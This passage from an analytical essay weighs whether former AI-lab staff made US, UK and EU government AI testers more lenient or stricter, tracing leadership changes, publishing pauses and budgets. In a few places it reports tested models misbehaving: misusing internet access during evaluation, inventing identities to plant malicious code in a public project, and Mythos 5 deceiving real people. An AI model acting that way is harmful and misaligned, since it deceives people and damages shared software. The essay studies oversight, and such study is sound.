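The match also depends on whom we count as staff. If we include Sacks and Krishnan, the US arguably ranks first for industry background in 2025, and the match disappears.

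A few more bodies would make the comparison much stronger. With four, the rankings by industry background and strictness would match exactly by chance only once in 24 times (4%). With five, the rankings could differ by one swap of neighbours and still be fairly convincing, because only 5 of the 120 possible orders match exactly or differ by one such swap. Canada and Australia have their own safety institutes, both partners of the UK institute, but they would help here only if they published findings about named models.

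### Washington from Kelly to Raman

The US center has changed leaders often enough that one can attempt a before-and-after comparison. The table groups its nine known reports on named developers' models by who was in charge.

| Period | Head of the center | Reports | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | 2, both on American models | First agreements with developers; new president in January |
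| February 2025 to April 2026 | Between Kelly and Burns | 3, one on American systems and two on Chinese models | New name; order to evaluate Chinese models |
| 20 to 23 April 2026 | Collin Burns | 0 | Legal fight between the government and Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | 2, both on Chinese models | Executive order; reported pause in publishing; three new agreements |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | 2, both on Chinese models | Secret testing framework; closer White House control |

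Publication did change after Kelly left. NIST's incomplete list of the center's news has nothing between January and late September 2025. When reports resumed, they described specific faults only in Chinese models. But Kelly left within weeks of Trump's inauguration, so nobody can separate the effects of the two events.

Burns's appointment came closest to a direct test of this question because he joined straight from Anthropic. If he had stayed for a year, researchers could have compared how the center treated Anthropic before and after he arrived. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department gave a milder account. It said Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it chose Fall,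 and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, so its account doesn't really contradict the first, and on either account Burns had no time to influence a test.

The episode is better evidence that politics affects staffing than that staffing affects oversight. The White House seems to have objected to one lab rather than to industry experience in general, since it had given Sacks and Krishnan far more power. If a government chooses officials to suit its policy, a later match between their backgrounds and the policy is very weak evidence that their backgrounds shaped it.

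Fall came from a research nonprofit and the Energy Department. CAISI published two evaluations in his three months, about three times the rate of the fourteen months before Burns, when it published three. Fall probably had little to do with the increase, because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the month he arrived, and the timing of the other report depended on when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

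The biggest reported change in publishing policy came in the middle of Fall's term. In June, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story. The center was expected to keep testing internally.

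Senator Budd sent his letter of protest to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models but did not ask it to expose any in American ones. So even the center's defenders in Congress may want something other than impartial testing.

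The center published three evaluations of Chinese models and two pieces of guidance after June, so ABC News overstated the case when it reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have lifted it for Chinese ones. Either way, the public lost less than the headlines suggested, because the center had not described a specific fault in an American model since January 2025.

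Fall resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). A department official claimed in Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department's April statement, as MeriTalk quoted it, gave no indication of this. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still acting director in November.

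The Kimi K3 report shows how arbitrary these dividing lines are. It came out three days after Fall resigned, so it is counted under Raman, though testing almost certainly began under Fall. The White House has since formed closer ties with the center. A White House official blamed the plan to move three of its senior people on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring it prominence and money.

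This evidence doesn't test the effect of an industry background, because only one of the four directors, Burns, came from an AI company, and he served less than a week.

### London after a spy-agency director arrived

Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, became interim director of the UK's AISI around September 2025. Transformer expected his appointment to cement the institute's focus on national security. AISI published more after his appointment, although an intelligence official might have been expected to publish less. It published 45 blog entries in the ten months from October 2025 to July 2026, up from 24 in the ten months from November 2024 to August 2025.

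The subjects changed too. Two of the 24 earlier titles and summaries mention cyber risks or cyber skills, compared with 11 of the 45 later ones. But all 11 date from after mid-February 2026, at least five months into Beaumont's term. Models were getting much better at hacking by then, which would have given the institute plenty to write about under any director.

The tone stayed about the same. The number of tests of named models rose from two to five, and judging by their titles and summaries, none of the seven tests reported a fault.

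Several other things changed around the time Beaumont arrived. Leung had just begun advising the prime minister, so she had less time for the institute. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. Britain and the US had agreed to exchange more staff between their testing bodies. Beaumont said he wanted evidence that would let the government act "with proportion and confidence", an aim that could justify publishing either more or less.

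Irving's departure is harder to date. He announced it in *Reflections on AISI*, which seems to be from spring 2026, saying he was moving back to California for family reasons and planned to keep advising the institute. His influence was broad by then, since he says about 80% of his technical advising was spread across most of its research teams. The institute's publishing pace fell slightly, from about 27 entries in the six months to the end of April 2026 to about 23 in the next six months.

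The tone became much sharper after the announcement. All three named faults in the stricter count appeared between August and October 2026, in the last three of the ten tests of named models. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. Something probably changed that summer, although two of the three reports concern the same incident and nobody chose the dividing line in advance.

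Much the best explanation for why the institute became more outspoken is that its testers had left the internet connection on for two models that turned out to be unusually willing to misuse it. We can trace how this produced the first report, and it has nothing to do with who was in charge. A critic of the labs could instead credit the departure of the institute's former DeepMind scientist, who was leaving at the time. But Leung was still chief technology officer when the incident report came out. Henry de Zoete also replaced Beaumont in August, so the same dates would equally support the theory that start-up founders are tougher than intelligence officials.

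If the capacity view is right, serious findings should become rarer after experienced insiders leave. They haven't so far, but it is too soon to expect a decline. Work that Irving shaped would still be coming out, and his advisory role means he has not left completely.

### Other explanations for the differences

The AI Office can fine a company that ignores its formal requests, so it has less need than a body without that power to embarrass companies in public. Officials preparing a case also have good reason to keep quiet. When Virkkunen declined to name the companies that had received requests in August, she made no public finding against a named company, but she may have been closer to imposing a penalty than the UK institute has ever been.

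In Washington, people outside the center hold the powers. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the weakness in Fable and stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models. The export controls that followed covered only Anthropic's models. No tester made that choice, so it should not count in a comparison between testers.

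The party in office also matters. NIST wrote, when it published the results, that the center's first DeepSeek evaluation was a response to Trump's AI Action Plan. The same researchers might have spent that month testing American models under a Democratic president.

In May 2024, under a Conservative government, the UK institute published its first results without naming the models. Six months later, under Labour, it named the model it had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Irving and Leung worked there both times, so their backgrounds can't explain the change. The election may not explain it either, because the institute had also begun testing jointly with its US counterpart by then.

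A body that relies on voluntary access risks losing it by criticizing the companies that grant it. On 5 May 2026, about two weeks after the department chose Fall, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A director who published a harsh report on one of them that summer would have put a new agreement at risk. Fall published none, but the White House had also told the center to pause its reports. Either reason is enough to explain his silence, and neither depends on his career in government and at a nonprofit.

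Testers also find more faults to report as models become more capable. A model from 2024 could not have spent days inventing identities to slip malicious code into a public project. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months. A tester who was equally strict in both years would therefore have published more alarming findings in 2026 than in 2024.

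Researchers can partly correct for this by running old and new models through the same test, as the institute did with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors. That comparison shows whether the model got worse, but not whether the institute would have published the same result two years earlier.

When oversight is reported privately, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or lenient. The White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The public record therefore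 doesn't show whether officials use the framework to demand serious changes before each release or hardly use it at all.

Irving gives a similar assurance about Britain, writing that much of the institute's activity is real but takes place "behind the scenes". He is in a position to know, but he was also trying to recruit his successor, which may have given him a reason to present the institute favourably.

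Self-selection is the hardest problem to deal with. The lab staff who leave for lower-paid public jobs may be the most worried, and Irving still thinks safety research is moving too slowly. People like him might have been just as tough on developers after a career at a university.

To separate the effect of worry from that of a lab career, we would want to compare a worried lab scientist with an equally worried professor in the same job. The UK institute came close to this when Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford academic, were both research directors. But they worked on different things, and the institute publishes in its own name, so we can't compare their decisions from the record.

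### The case that industry people made oversight lenient

The most convincing version of this case is about what officials never proposed, and it accuses nobody of hiding faults. The UK institute had more senior people from the labs than either of the other bodies, and in almost three years it never publicly said that a named company had released a model too early. In 2025 it mostly kept its test results anonymous. None of its titles or summaries mentions a test of a DeepMind model, although one of its most senior scientists came from DeepMind.

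This could happen in good faith, if Irving's "AI lab blinders" are common among former lab staff and extend to launch dates. It would also benefit the developer, which gets skilled testers for free and can say that the government examined its model.

The best reply to critics is that ministers set these limits before most of the lab people arrived. The 2023 founding paper had already ruled out any role in release decisions, and Irving started the following April. The US center also weakens the critics' case, because it had fewer people from the labs and was even quieter about American companies. If a lab background were the main cause of the silence, the center should have been more outspoken.

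The critics' case in Washington is stronger when it concerns politicians. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests", among other things, for weakening trust in its oversight of AI. This criticism could be right even if every tester at the government's AI center were a career scientist.

The reply is weakest on DeepMind, because the limits on the institute's role don't explain why it named OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not DeepMind's. It may have tested DeepMind's models under stricter confidentiality terms, or found nothing worth a separate report. Outsiders couldn't distinguish either explanation from favouritism, though it would be strange for the institute to protect one of Irving's former employers while exposing another, OpenAI.

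### The case that they made it more rigorous

The opposite case relies mainly on events in the autumn of 2026. The body with the most lab alumni published the most damaging government findings about OpenAI, where Leung and Irving had worked, and Anthropic, in which the body's chair had once held shares. It published the results on GPT-6 Astra by choice. Loyal former employees could easily have helped OpenAI by leaving out the comparison with its older models. Former insiders probably also knew better than most where to look.

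The best argument against crediting industry staff is the difference in funding. The UK institute has about eight times the US center's budget and more than three times its staff, yet it published five adverse findings to the center's four. The center produced far more findings per dollar, although most were about Chinese models that anyone could download. Also, no British minister is known to have told the institute to stop publishing. With £66 million a year and the same freedom, the center might have published just as much about American models, even with hardly anyone from a lab on its staff.

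A more basic objection is that strictness can itself serve a company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House until June 2022, hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in the company. This happened before any of the three bodies existed, and supporting the same policy as a company does not prove that someone is working for it. But a developer that already spends heavily on safety may well gain from rules that its rivals would find expensive, so strict officials are not necessarily independent.

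This objection is stronger against rules than against test results. Anthropic might profit from a law that requires every developer to test for dangerous behaviour, but it is much harder to see what the company gained when the UK institute told the public that Mythos 5 had deceived real people and tried to plant malicious code.
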